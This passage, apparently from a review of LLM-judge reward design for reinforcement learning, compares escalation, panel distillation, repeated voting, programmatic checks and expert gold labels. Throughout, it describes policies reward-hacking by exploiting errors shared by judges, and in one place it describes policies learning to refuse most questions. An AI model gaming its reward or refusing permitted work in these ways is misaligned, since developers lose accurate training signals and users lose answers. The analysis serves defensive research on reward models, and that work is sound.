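With escalation, a cheap judge scores every answer and passes its low-confidence cases to an expensive judge. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated this on nine sets of answers with human labels. On most sets, escalation matched the best LLM judge for less than half its cost. But it hardly improved accuracy. With a second judge from the vendors' cheaper tier, the combination beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when they chose the escalation threshold on the test answers themselves.

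This is because both kinds of judge make the same mistakes. When one of the cheap models was confidently wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors were independent.

Training would probably make this worse. Escalation catches only answers that the cheap judge scores with low confidence, so a policy gains most from wrong answers that the cheap judge accepts with high confidence. As those answers become more common, a smaller share reaches the expensive judge, and the run costs less while the reward becomes less accurate. Sending a random sample of the high-confidence verdicts to the expensive judge would reveal some of these wrong answers, but not the ones that both judges accept.

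Distillation trains one model to reproduce the verdicts of a whole panel, so that each answer needs one call instead of several. *JudgePanel* (2026) describes a compact judge designed to do a panel's deliberation. Training builds the panel's shared errors into the new model along with its knowledge. The developer can no longer replace one bad member, or use disagreement between members to find their individual errors. The panel's verdicts also concern answers collected before distillation, which may be very different from what the policy writes later.

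One of the cheap models in Rao and Callison-Burch's study may have inherited errors in this way. Its released training code uses GPT-5.6-sol to label some examples, and one of the study's LLM judges is also from the GPT-5.6 family. The LLM judges repeated 86.5% of this model's most confident errors, compared with 48% expected by chance. Rao and Callison-Burch mention shared training labels as one possible cause.

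### More judge calls or more gold checks

Repeating a call reduces random noise, but strong judges have little of it. When Yazdani and colleagues asked for each verdict three times, only 1.3% of the verdicts differed from the majority. Tripling the number of calls would therefore have changed about one verdict in 80.

Repeating the judge call can also strengthen an exploit. Suppose the judge accepts a certain kind of wrong answer 90% of the time. A majority of three samples accepts it 97% of the time, and a majority of five accepts it 99% of the time. Voting reduces only the mistakes that the judge makes less than half the time. If the judge accepts a wrong answer 30% of the time, a majority of five accepts it 16% of the time.

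Adding different judges helps more than calling the same judge again, but a panel of many judges is often worth only about two independent ones. Rao and Callison-Burch found no panel that was clearly more accurate than its best member. The five-judge majority that Yue and Vance tested took five times as many calls as a single judge, and policies trained with it still learned to refuse most questions about the capitals of former states.

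Outside evidence can correct errors that more judging leaves in place. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* tested this on 100 prompts with explicit requirements, such as a word count or a required phrase. The judge scored the same 16 answers per prompt ten times, yet the top-ranked answer met all the requirements in only 48% of cases. Adding short programs that check the requirements raised this to 69.5%. In training, the programs raised the average over three benchmarks from 47.8 to 49.9, and they take almost no compute to run. But once such a program is part of the reward, the policy optimizes against it, so it no longer counts as a gold check.

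For essays or medical advice, a gold check means paying people, so the choice between gold checks and more judge calls is less obvious. Suppose a judge call costs a tenth of a cent and an expert's label costs $5. With ten criteria and one order, each extra judge adds 768,000 calls over 300 steps, so two extra judges cost $1,536. The same money buys about 300 labels, which is far too few to train on but enough to find a common exploit. If 5% of the answers that the judge accepts are wrong in the same way, a random sample of 100 accepted answers has a 99% chance of containing at least one of them.

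Some of the budget is better spent on testing the judge before training. Lyu and colleagues showed each judge 14 known non-answers on each of 471 problems. This takes 6,594 calls, less than a tenth of the calls in one plain run. All their audits took about 12 hours on an L4, a small GPU, while the whole project took about 242 GPU-hours.

The blind judge in Zhou's experiments is one of the most durable corrections and also among those that need the least computation. It never sees the policy's answer, so it can solve each problem once and use that solution for all eight rollouts. This takes 32 judge calls per step instead of 256, or none during training if the developer stores the solutions beforehand. Yue and Vance's reward based on the policy's own majority answer works similarly but needs no judge, only 32 samples for each of 750 questions, or 24,000 short answers. But a wrong stored answer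 rewards the same mistake every time its prompt comes up, so a developer with a few hundred labels should use some of them to check the stored answers before training.
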